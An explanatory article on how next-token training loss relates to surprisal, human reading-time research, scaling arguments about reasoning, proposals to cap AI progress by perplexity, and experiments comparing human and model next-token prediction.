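# Which tokens next-token training rewards: evidence from human surprisal research and from training loss

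## Surprisal, training loss and what it means to reward a token

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give a higher probability to whatever came next in the text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is higher when the model gave the text that came next a lower probability. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, use the surprisal of each word in a passage to predict how long people will spend reading that word.

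Research on human surprisal and research on training loss share a unit of measurement, so results from both are relevant to what training does to a model. Some researchers hold that a model can reach a very low average surprisal only by modelling the reasoning and intentions of the people who wrote the text. However, grammar and familiar phrasing make much of any text fairly predictable, and the words that call for reasoning may be few. How strongly training rewards a model for predicting these words depends on what one counts.

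### Tokens, surprisal and loss

A token is the unit a model predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. If the model gives probability q to the token that actually comes next, the surprisal of that token is −log q, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token has a surprisal of 0 bits if the model was certain of it, 1 bit if its probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and about 20 bits if it was one in a million. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

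The logarithm is there because probabilities along a text multiply. The model's probability for a whole text of N tokens is q(1) × q(2) × … × q(N), where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by N gives an average:

training loss = −(1/N) log [q(1) × q(2) × … × q(N)] = the mean surprisal per token

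So maximizing the probability of the training text is the same as minimizing its average surprisal, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss. The standard form of this loss weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as a token in the last line of a calculation.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal (2 to the power of the loss in bits, or e to the power of the loss in nats). A model with a loss of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, so it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should compare their models on perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The measure applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants. Pachocki also treats a predictor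 and a compressor as equivalent, because a good code can use about as many bits for each token as the token's surprisal, so a lower loss means a shorter file.

"Reward" here means only that predicting a token better lowers the loss. Next-token training does not use reward in the reinforcement learning sense, which is a score that a system receives for what it does.

### From tokens to words

People read words, and many words span several tokens. The probability of such a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use the example "matron", which GPT-2's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into "mat" and "ron". If a model gave "mat" a probability of 1/64 and then "ron" a probability of 1/2, the whole word would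 have a probability of 1/128 and a surprisal of 6 + 1 = 7 bits.

Tokenisers of this type attach the space between words to the front of the following token, so "I was a mat" doesn't show whether the last word is complete. The model still gives some probability to "ron", which would make the word "matron". This lowers the probability of the next word, "in", so some of the surprisal that belongs to the unlikely "mat" is counted under "in". Oh and Schuler correct for this by multiplying a word's probability by the chance that a new word begins right after it, and dividing by the chance that a new word began where it did. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently derived the same correction and applied it to two earlier analyses. The measured quantities shifted by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions of both analyses did not change.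 The correction mostly moves surprisal from one word to its neighbour, so the total over a passage hardly changes. It matters when researchers compare individual words with reading times, but very little for the training loss.

### The part of the loss that no predictor can remove

Some surprisal is the model's fault and some lies in the text. To separate the two, fix a context and write p(i) for the true probability that token i follows it: the share of cases in which i would come next if one could collect endless texts with that same beginning. Write q(i) for the model's probability. The model's average surprisal in that context is then

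Σ p(i) log [1/q(i)] = Σ p(i) log [1/p(i)] + Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which is called the irreducible loss because it does not depend on q, so nothing the model learns can change it. The second term, the reducible loss, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere.

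The split between irreducible and avoidable loss applies to averages over possible continuations. A single token's surprisal doesn't show how much of it a better predictor could have avoided. Real contexts also rarely repeat word for word, so nobody can tabulate p, and any figure for the irreducible loss is an estimate. The irreducible loss also depends on how much context the predictor has. For example, a reader can't predict the result of a die roll from the previous sentence alone, but can if they also read that result two pages earlier.

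### What training does with each token

Training changes a model by gradient descent: it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect is easiest to follow at the model's last step. There the model produces one raw score z(i), a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax formula, q(i) = exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j). In nats, the surprisal of the token y that actually came next is

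−log q(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j)

The derivative of the last term with respect to z(i) is exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j), which is q(i). The term −z(y) contributes −1 for the true token and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore q(y) − 1 on the true token's logit and q(i) on every other logit. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the true token's logit, by more when the model assigned that token a lower probability, and lowers each other logit in proportion to its token's probability.

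Now average over the tokens that could have come next. Token i appears with probability p(i), so the −1 arrives with that frequency, and the expected gradient on its logit is

q(i) − p(i)

the model's distribution minus the true one. Where the two agree, the expected push is zero. Individual tokens still jostle the model, but the jolts cancel.

Two tokens can each have a surprisal of 3 bits for different reasons. Suppose a record of a board game reads "The eight-sided die came up", and a number follows. The die is fair, and the model gives each face a probability of 1/8. Now suppose a story reads "Seven people got on the empty bus, three got off at the next stop, and that left", and the next word is "four". Arithmetic determines the answer, but the model gives "four" a probability of only 1/8 and spreads the rest over other words.

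| | Die roll | People left on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Irreducible part (entropy) | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Reducible part (KL divergence) | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Gradient on the logit of the token that appears, one occasion | −7/8 | −7/8 |
| Average gradient on that same logit over many such occasions | 0 | −7/8 |

On a single occasion the optimiser receives the same signal from both. Over eight rolls, though, a given face comes up about once, with a gradient of −7/8, and fails to come up about seven times, with a gradient of +1/8 each time, and the sum is zero. The bus sentence pushes the same way whenever a text like it appears, until the model gives "four" nearly all the probability. Only the bus sentence has anything left to teach. (Earlier in training the die had something to teach as well, namely that the eight faces are equally likely.)

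The cancellation assumes fresh text. A model trained many times on the same record of rolls can memorise it, which lowers the loss on that record but not on the next one. Reducible loss can also be hard to reduce. If a text gives a very long number and then its prime factors, the number determines the factors, so the loss on them is reducible in principle, but a model may never find a way to compute them. And because the logits all depend on shared parameters, two tokens with the same gap between q and p can change the model by quite different amounts. Reducible loss therefore shows where a model has room to learn, but does not determine how much it will learn there.

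### Three ways to count a reward

The claim that training "rewards" a class of tokens can mean that the class accounts for a large share of the total loss, of the reducible loss, or of the model's improvement during training. These three shares can differ widely. In an invented example, a passage has 100 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Before training, the model assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so each token in the passage has a loss of 16 bits.

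| Kind of token | Number | Bits each now | Irreducible bits each | Share of total loss | Share of reducible loss | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and stock phrasing | 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 51% | 60% | 95% |
| Open choices, such as new names | 8 | 10 | 10 | 45% | 0% | 3% |
| Answers that take inference | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3% | 40% | 2% |

The two tokens that require inference account for 3% of the loss, 2% of the model's improvement so far and 40% of the improvement still possible. The eight open choices account for a large share of the loss, but the model can't improve on them any further.

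Each kind of token's share of the improvement also depends on the stretch of training measured. Suppose that in the final phase the model's loss fell from 1.05 bits to 1 bit on each of the ninety routine tokens and from 5 bits to 3 on each of the two that take inference, with no change on the names. The loss then fell by 4.5 bits in total on the routine tokens and by 4 bits on the inference tokens, so the inference tokens account for 47% of the improvement in that phase.

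Researchers can measure total loss directly, and they can measure improvement by comparing copies of a model saved during training. Reducible loss is harder to measure. If a stronger model has lower loss on a class of tokens, at least the difference between the two models' losses was reducible, but the stronger model's own loss may still be well above the lowest achievable.

### Rare, surprising, and dependent on inference

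Discussions of "hard" tokens tend to conflate rarity with unpredictability. A rare word has a low overall frequency, whatever its context. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, counted words in about 33 billion tokens of text, sorted the words of four reading studies into fifths by frequency, and treated the bottom fifth as rare. But a rare word can be predictable in context. After "On the first day of Christmas my true love gave to me a", the word "partridge" has almost no surprisal for anyone who knows the song. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, note that a word's frequency stays effectively constant for months at least, while its predictability may be radically different at every encounter.

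A token has high surprisal when the model gives it a low probability in context, so even a very common word can have high surprisal. The standard example is "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most people take "raced" as the main verb and expect the sentence to end at "barn". The sentence is grammatical only if "raced past the barn" describes the horse, as in "the horse that was raced past the barn". Hale, in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), calculated surprisals for this sentence from a small grammar with probabilities attached to its rules. "Fell" had a surprisal of about 5.9 bits, and no earlier word had more than 1 bit.

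An inference-dependent token, common or rare, is one that a predictor predicts better by working something out from the context than by following surface patterns. For example, the answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is "No", since 91 is 7 times 13. "No" is one of the most common words in English, and a model that splits its guess evenly between "Yes" and "No" has a loss of only 1 bit. A model that can do the division still gets a lower loss, but a search for inference among the rarest or most surprising tokens would miss this one. Whether a token is inference-dependent also depends on what the predictor already knows, because a model that has memorised a list of primes has nothing to work out.

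### Surprisal as a theory of reading

Hale was interested in the people who stumble over the barn sentence, and proposed that the time a person spends on a word is proportional to its surprisal. On this account, a reader keeps track of every grammatical analysis that fits the words so far, and each new word rules some of them out. The more probability the eliminated analyses held, the harder the word is. "Fell" is hard because it rules out the main-verb reading, which had held a lot of probability.

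*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007; in print 2008) derived the same formula in a more general way. Levy assumed that a reader holds a probability distribution over possible interpretations of the sentence, and measured the difficulty of a word as the KL divergence between the distributions after and before reading it. A new word rules out the interpretations that do not contain it and multiplies the probability of each of the others by 1/P(word). The divergence is the logarithm of that factor, which is the word's surprisal. For example, a word with probability 1/8 rules out interpretations holding seven eighths of the probability and multiplies the probability of the rest by eight, so its surprisal is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Any two models that give the same word probabilities therefore predict the same difficulties, whatever grammar or mechanism they use, so psycholinguists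 can take probabilities from a language model without assuming that it works like a mind.

Levy's divergence has the same formula as the reducible part of the training loss, but it compares a reader's beliefs before and after a word, while the reducible loss compares a model's predictions with the true frequencies. A reader who sees the result of a fair eight-sided die updates by 3 bits, but a model that already gives each face a probability of 1/8 has no reducible loss. So if the theory holds, reading times track a word's full surprisal for the reader, including the part that no predictor could remove.

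Most of the data come from two methods. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a button to reveal each word in turn, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, the participant reads ordinary text while a device records where the eyes rest. The eyes alternate between fixations, when they hold still, and saccades, quick jumps that sometimes go backwards (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*). Eye-tracking measures include first-pass duration, which runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they first leave it, and go-past duration, which runs until they move to the right of the word and so includes any rereading of earlier text. Button presses cannot separate these stages, and Timkey and colleagues consider self-paced reading coarser and less natural than eye-tracking.

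Smith and Levy used both eye-tracking and self-paced reading to measure how reading time changes with surprisal. The eye-tracking data came from ten people who each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text. The self-paced data came from 35 students, but they excluded three who scored at chance on comprehension questions. They estimated word probabilities with a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. After allowing for word length and frequency, they found that reading time rose linearly with surprisal, for words ranging from nearly certain to one in a million. Part of the delay fell on later words, an effect known as spillover. In eye-tracking the delay extended to the next word, while in self-paced reading it began only at the next word and lasted through the third. The total slowdown was nearly identical in the two methods.

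The linear relation between surprisal and reading time rules out a simpler account, in which readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. Reading time would then fall linearly as probability rises, and words with probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million would take almost equally long, because readers would nearly always fail to guess either. On the logarithmic account, the difference in reading time between those two words is twice the difference between a word that is certain to appear and the one-in-a-hundred word. Smith and Levy also proposed an explanation for the logarithm. If people process a word in small fragments, the fragments' probabilities multiply while their processing times add. The more fragments there are, the closer the total time comes to a logarithmic function of the word's probability, almost regardless of how each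 fragment's processing time depends on its own probability.

Later work mostly supports them. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six datasets with more than 2.2 million data points and found that surprisal had a roughly linear effect, even though their statistical method could have fitted a curve of almost any shape. The main contrary result came from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), who ran a large self-paced reading experiment with controlled sentences and found that reading time followed raw probability. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, tested the same sentences with eye-tracking and found a logarithmic effect. The effect was clearest when the probabilities came from GPT-2, which can distinguish between very unlikely words.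 Studies that estimate probabilities from human guesses usually collect too few to do this.

The effect of surprisal on reading time is real but modest. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, an increase of one standard deviation in surprisal lengthened reading time by about 2.1%. Researchers therefore measure how well a model's surprisal values fit reading times by how much they improve a statistical prediction that already includes factors such as word length and frequency. This fit need not improve as the model's loss falls. Oh and colleagues found that larger models, which predict text better, fit reading times worse.

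## The argument that the last fraction of a bit requires reasoning

Language models predict text better as developers make them larger, and one influential argument holds that this can't go on indefinitely unless they learn to reason. Its best-known version is Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3. Branwen observes that people rely on logic, causality and common sense when they write, even where they never spell these out. A model learns the easy regularities first, and most of the avoidable errors that remain are then in places where the writer relied on something harder.

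### From letter frequencies to common sense

Branwen traces the stages in bits per character, starting from a model that gives all 256 possible values of a byte the same probability.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation and plurals | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | under 3 |
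| Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense | about 2 |
| Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |

These are rough illustrations, and researchers have since measured the order in which models learn. The early stages go quickly because every character is evidence about letter frequencies, whereas a particular word may not appear in a dozen samples. At around 2 bits, models built on n-gram statistics start to fall behind. They can memorise ever longer stretches of text, but they can't track whether a bracket or quotation mark is still open.

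By this point, mistakes that any reader would notice add very little to the model's loss. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned to link names with gender gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, so the pronoun adds 1 bit to its loss. For a model that has learned the link for this name, the pronoun adds almost nothing. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, which is consistent with Branwen's figure of less than 0.02. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the average difference over a whole corpus would be smaller. Branwen estimates that longer-range errors, such as calling someone "dead" ten sentences after calling the same person "alive", add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

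"She", like the "No" in the prime-number example, is a very common word, so the argument is about rare occasions, not rare words.

Branwen estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, at least 0.4 bits better than models of the time. Later experiments cast doubt on whether people predict text better than models at all. Branwen attributes the gap to everything the models fail to understand, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze, which step an essay's argument needs next, or what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner wants. Getting one of these right improves prediction slightly, in a few texts. Branwen says that "the last bits are deepest" because an ideal predictor would need to get all of them right.

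Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter version in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Suppose a model reads a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. If there are eight equally plausible suspects, the name carries 3 bits of surprisal for a predictor that hasn't followed the clues and almost none for one that has solved the case. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, solving the case lowers the average surprisal by about 0.00002 bits per token.

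Correctly predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel would be weaker evidence of reasoning than the example suggests. The training data might have included a review that gave away the ending, or the model might have learned that the culprit in such books is often the least suspicious character. The clues might also be insufficient to identify the culprit, in which case part of the surprisal is irreducible. However, a model that infers the right culprit in earlier chapters can predict that character's evasive answers slightly better, so training may reward working out the plot through tiny reductions in loss on many tokens, not just on the name.

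### What one token in ten thousand is worth

Savings like these look negligible as an average and enormous as a total. Suppose that one token in 10,000 needs an inference, and that a model which makes it lowers the token's surprisal from 3 bits to 0.5, by raising its probability from 1/8 to about 0.71. The average saving is

(3 − 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.00025 bits per token

and over a training text of 10 trillion tokens the total is

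0.00025 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 2.5 billion bits

Averaged over all tokens, the inference would barely move a loss curve. Suppose the per-token difference between two models' surprisals has a standard deviation of 1 bit. A comparison on a million tokens then has a standard error of 0.001 bits, four times the average effect, and reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 64 million tokens. Yet a hundred test passages that end on the right kind of token would easily reveal the difference, because it is 2.5 bits on those tokens. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped learning to make inferences.

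The average also understates the effect of such a token when it does come up. At a probability of 1/8, the gradient on the token's logit is −7/8, the same as in the bus passengers example, however rare such tokens are. But the token's share of the combined update is small. In a batch of 4 million tokens, about 400 would need an inference, and their gradients would be combined with those from all the other tokens, which may push the same parameters in different directions.

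The total saving of 2.5 billion bits is about 310 megabytes. If one thinks of training as compression, a program that could make all these inferences would reduce the overall size as long as it was shorter than that. But the standard training loss doesn't count a model's length, and gradient descent can't acquire a finished program in one step. It makes small changes, each of which has to lower the loss at the time. The saving from these inferences also grows with the amount of text, but so does the saving from every other improvement in prediction. If a model saved a thousandth of a bit on each of the other 9,999 tokens, it would save four times as much as the inference does. A small model might lower its loss more by using its capacity there.

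Neither figure measures how many different kinds of inference are involved. The 10 trillion tokens contain a billion such occasions. If all of them need the same kind of step, the model gets a billion examples of it, but if nearly all need different kinds, it may get only one or two examples of each.

Branwen argues that the variety of the data forces a model to generalise. A network first learns whatever is easiest, which often means memorising. It can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take. But it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough examples it learns the general procedure instead. Branwen expects the most benefit from problems that are similar but not identical. Everyday problems come up so often that a separate routine for each is enough, and the very rarest may have too few examples for the model to do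 anything except memorise the answers.

Branwen also compares the last bits to the few decisions in a lifetime that can land someone in jail. A slightly better average matters a great deal if the improvement is in those decisions. This is a good reason for people to care about the last bits, but it doesn't make training emphasize them, because the loss gives a consequential token the same weight as a comma.

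### Whether models could get there

Branwen never found the argument convincing on its own. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that any real model would reach that loss. There might not be enough text in existence for a model to distinguish subtle reasoning from noise, or models might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could do so much more than GPT-2.

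The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, thought that this evidence was too weak. nostalgebraist accepted that the loss would keep falling with scale, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text. nostalgebraist also accepted that a perfect predictor would have a large share of human abilities, since it would have to be able to write advanced mathematics textbooks or play every part in a debate between leading economists. But nostalgebraist questioned how quickly scaling would produce these abilities. The ones that matter might emerge only in the last reduction in loss before the entropy, one so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from sampling noise. In that case, no affordable increase in scale would reach them.

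To find out, one has to look at what real models gain as their loss falls. In the original tests, GPT-3 was given 10 to 100 solved examples of a task in its prompt and had to complete a new one. nostalgebraist pointed out that on most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Prompting couldn't show whether GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had helped very little. A model trained to continue text has to reproduce writers' ignorance and mistakes as well as their knowledge, so it may give a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. A larger model may also score better only because it is better at guessing which task the prompt is meant to set.

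Branwen's figures also mix units. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, a fall of roughly half, but the first number is in bits and the second in nats. In bits, GPT-3's loss was about 2.5, so the fall was closer to a quarter. If anything, this helps Branwen's case, because the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Branwen calculated.

The shape of the loss gives another reason to doubt that reasoning would arrive all at once. Surprisal is a convex function of probability. It falls steeply when the probability is low and flattens out as the probability rises. Take two tokens that each have a probability of 1/8. Raising both to 1/4 reduces their total surprisal by 2 bits. Adding the same 25 percentage points to just one of them, which raises it to 3/8, reduces the total by only 1.6 bits. Other things being equal, a model gains more from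 becoming slightly better at many things than from mastering one. This fits nostalgebraist's expectation that scale would mostly make existing abilities more reliable.

But the loss is convex only in the model's probabilities, not in its parameters, which training adjusts. Learning half of a procedure for long multiplication may not reduce the loss at all, while learning the last missing piece improves thousands of answers at once. Branwen expected a sudden improvement of this kind when a model goes from memorising sums to doing arithmetic. Convexity affects how much the loss rewards partial success, but whether partial success is possible depends on the task.

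Both essays made some forecasts that turned out to be wrong. nostalgebraist expected larger language models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work but stay weak at abstract reasoning, and they wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. nostalgebraist was right about routine work but wrong about reasoning, since models now produce new mathematics. Even when the post came out, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. Branwen wrongly thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. But Branwen also raised the possibility of much larger models that work with images and video as well as text and learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, including coding. A note added to the essay in 2025 says that this is roughly what happened.

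The failure of nostalgebraist's forecast doesn't by itself show that Branwen was right. The forecast was about what larger models would gain from lower loss, and much of the progress in reasoning came from other sources.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI published the log-perplexity (loss in nats per token) of 13 base models, which lets outsiders compare loss with ability across several generations of models. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about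 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki places the start of transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8.

The fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.8 is 0.11 nats, or about 0.16 bits. That is more than 600 times the saving in the one-in-10,000 example, and it is easy to measure. So these abilities did not depend on a reduction in loss too small to detect. But an average over a sample of code doesn't show which tokens improved. Much of the fall could come from better knowledge of programming libraries and conventions, with a small part from the tokens that require reasoning. Nobody knew beforehand where on the scale a given ability would appear, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Branwen had asked in 2020 what a further 30% improvement in loss would bring, and knew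 of nobody who could answer.

OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use the measure to regulate the pace of AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

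Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. As the basis for a limit, Kaplan finds it lacking. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The Chinese-language column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

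| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model. The scores of three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

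These comparisons don't refute Branwen, who argues that a low enough loss requires understanding, not that better reasoning requires a lower loss. They are also what we would expect if nostalgebraist was right that text prediction conceals abilities. A base model has to imitate people who get things wrong, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. We can't tell from the index how much of the 22 points was latent in the base model and how much reinforcement learning added.

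Kaplan also worries about what companies would do under a cap. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Companies might also find ways to make a model's perplexity artificially high. In an extreme example from Ivanov (2026), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is otherwise.

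Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He used 19 reasoning models with openly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the research group Epoch AI's capability index to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same for loss measured on code, web pages or other text, so OpenAI's choice of code seems to matter less than some critics feared. If the leading closed models behave in the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because a cap would give developers a reason to put all their effort into post-training, which they didn't have when the models in the sample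 were built.

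## People and language models guessing the same next tokens

When researchers had people and language models guess the same tokens, quite small models did better than people. Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character for human prediction follows a long tradition of treating people as the standard that a language model has to reach, which goes back to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1951. Mahoney wrote in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that predicting text as well as a human "is equivalent to solving the artificial intelligence problem".

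### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a player reads the start of a passage and guesses the next character, which is one of the 26 letters or a space. The player keeps guessing until correct, then moves on to the next character. In one passage of 102 characters, the player was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only 8 times. Most errors in such games come at the beginning of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

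To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon imagined that the player has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Someone could send the twin only the number of guesses that each character took, and the twin could reconstruct the passage. The list of numbers therefore contains all the information in the text, and the text's entropy can't be higher than the list's. If q(i) is the share of characters that the player gets on guess number i, then

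upper bound = −Σ q(i) log₂ q(i)

lower bound = Σ i [q(i) − q(i+1)] log₂ i

There are two bounds because the number of guesses doesn't show how sure the player was. A player might get 80% of characters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. The entropy would be 0.72 bits per character if every character was an 80–20 choice, but only 0.4 bits if 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were coin flips.

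Shannon asked a person to guess the next character in 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, showing them about 100 characters before each guess. The person's first guess was right for 80 of the 100 passages, and Shannon used the guesses to estimate that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

These are bounds on the entropy of English, not measurements of a person's loss. The upper bound is the loss of a predictor that uses the player's ranking and always gives guess number i a probability of q(i). To reach the lower bound, the player would also have to know exactly how likely each guess was to be right. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that Shannon's player only has to name the most likely character, while a language model has to estimate probabilities. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on the next character, so that misjudging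 the odds cost them money. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives their result as 1.25 to 1.35 bits, which is at the top of Shannon's range, while Branwen's 0.7 is near the bottom.

The range also applies only to a reader who has seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the loss of four fairly small models on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the loss was within Shannon's bounds, but it kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tried. So a long document contains more information useful for prediction than Shannon's game could measure.

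### Guessing the next token

The most direct comparison of people and models is by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They paid 60 people $30 an hour to play a guessing game on a website. The players were either connected with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, or members of a Facebook group. Each player worked through a random extract from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the single most likely next token. The website then showed the correct token, and the player guessed the one after it.

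The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, also beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the models might have seen the test pages in training. To check how much this could matter, Shlegeris and colleagues compared three models' accuracy on text from their training data with their accuracy on held-out text. The two figures never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points, so memorised pages probably explain very little of the gap.

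A more serious problem is that a person who expects the word "matron" has no reason to know where the tokeniser splits it. The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, and the analysis left out invisible tokens such as line breaks, but players could still lose points for splitting a word in the wrong place. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens that were complete words, which made up 62% of the data, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

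They give more than one possible reason for this. Players may have struggled with the way the tokeniser cuts up text, in which case much of the original gap had little to do with understanding language. The filter also changes which words count, and people may simply be better at words common enough to have their own token. Rare proper nouns often consist of several tokens, so the filter tends to remove them, and models have an advantage on these words because they know far more names than any player does. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but on any of them, a good part of the models' lead came from spelling conventions and knowledge of names.

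### Estimating human perplexity

Accuracy counts only the first guess, and training doesn't optimise it, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, they asked players to compare two at a time. A player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next one. One was the true token, and GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, had generated the other. The player then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the true one, choosing from 11 values that ranged from 1% to 99%.

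Such answers are enough to calculate a surprisal, because probabilities add up to one. Let h(y) be the probability that a person implicitly gives the true token y, and let r(x) = h(x)/h(y) be how likely the person finds token x compared with y. Then

1/h(y) = Σ r(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. If there were only three tokens, and a player found the other two half as likely and a quarter as likely as the true one, the sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. The true token would have a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%, and a surprisal of 0.81 bits.

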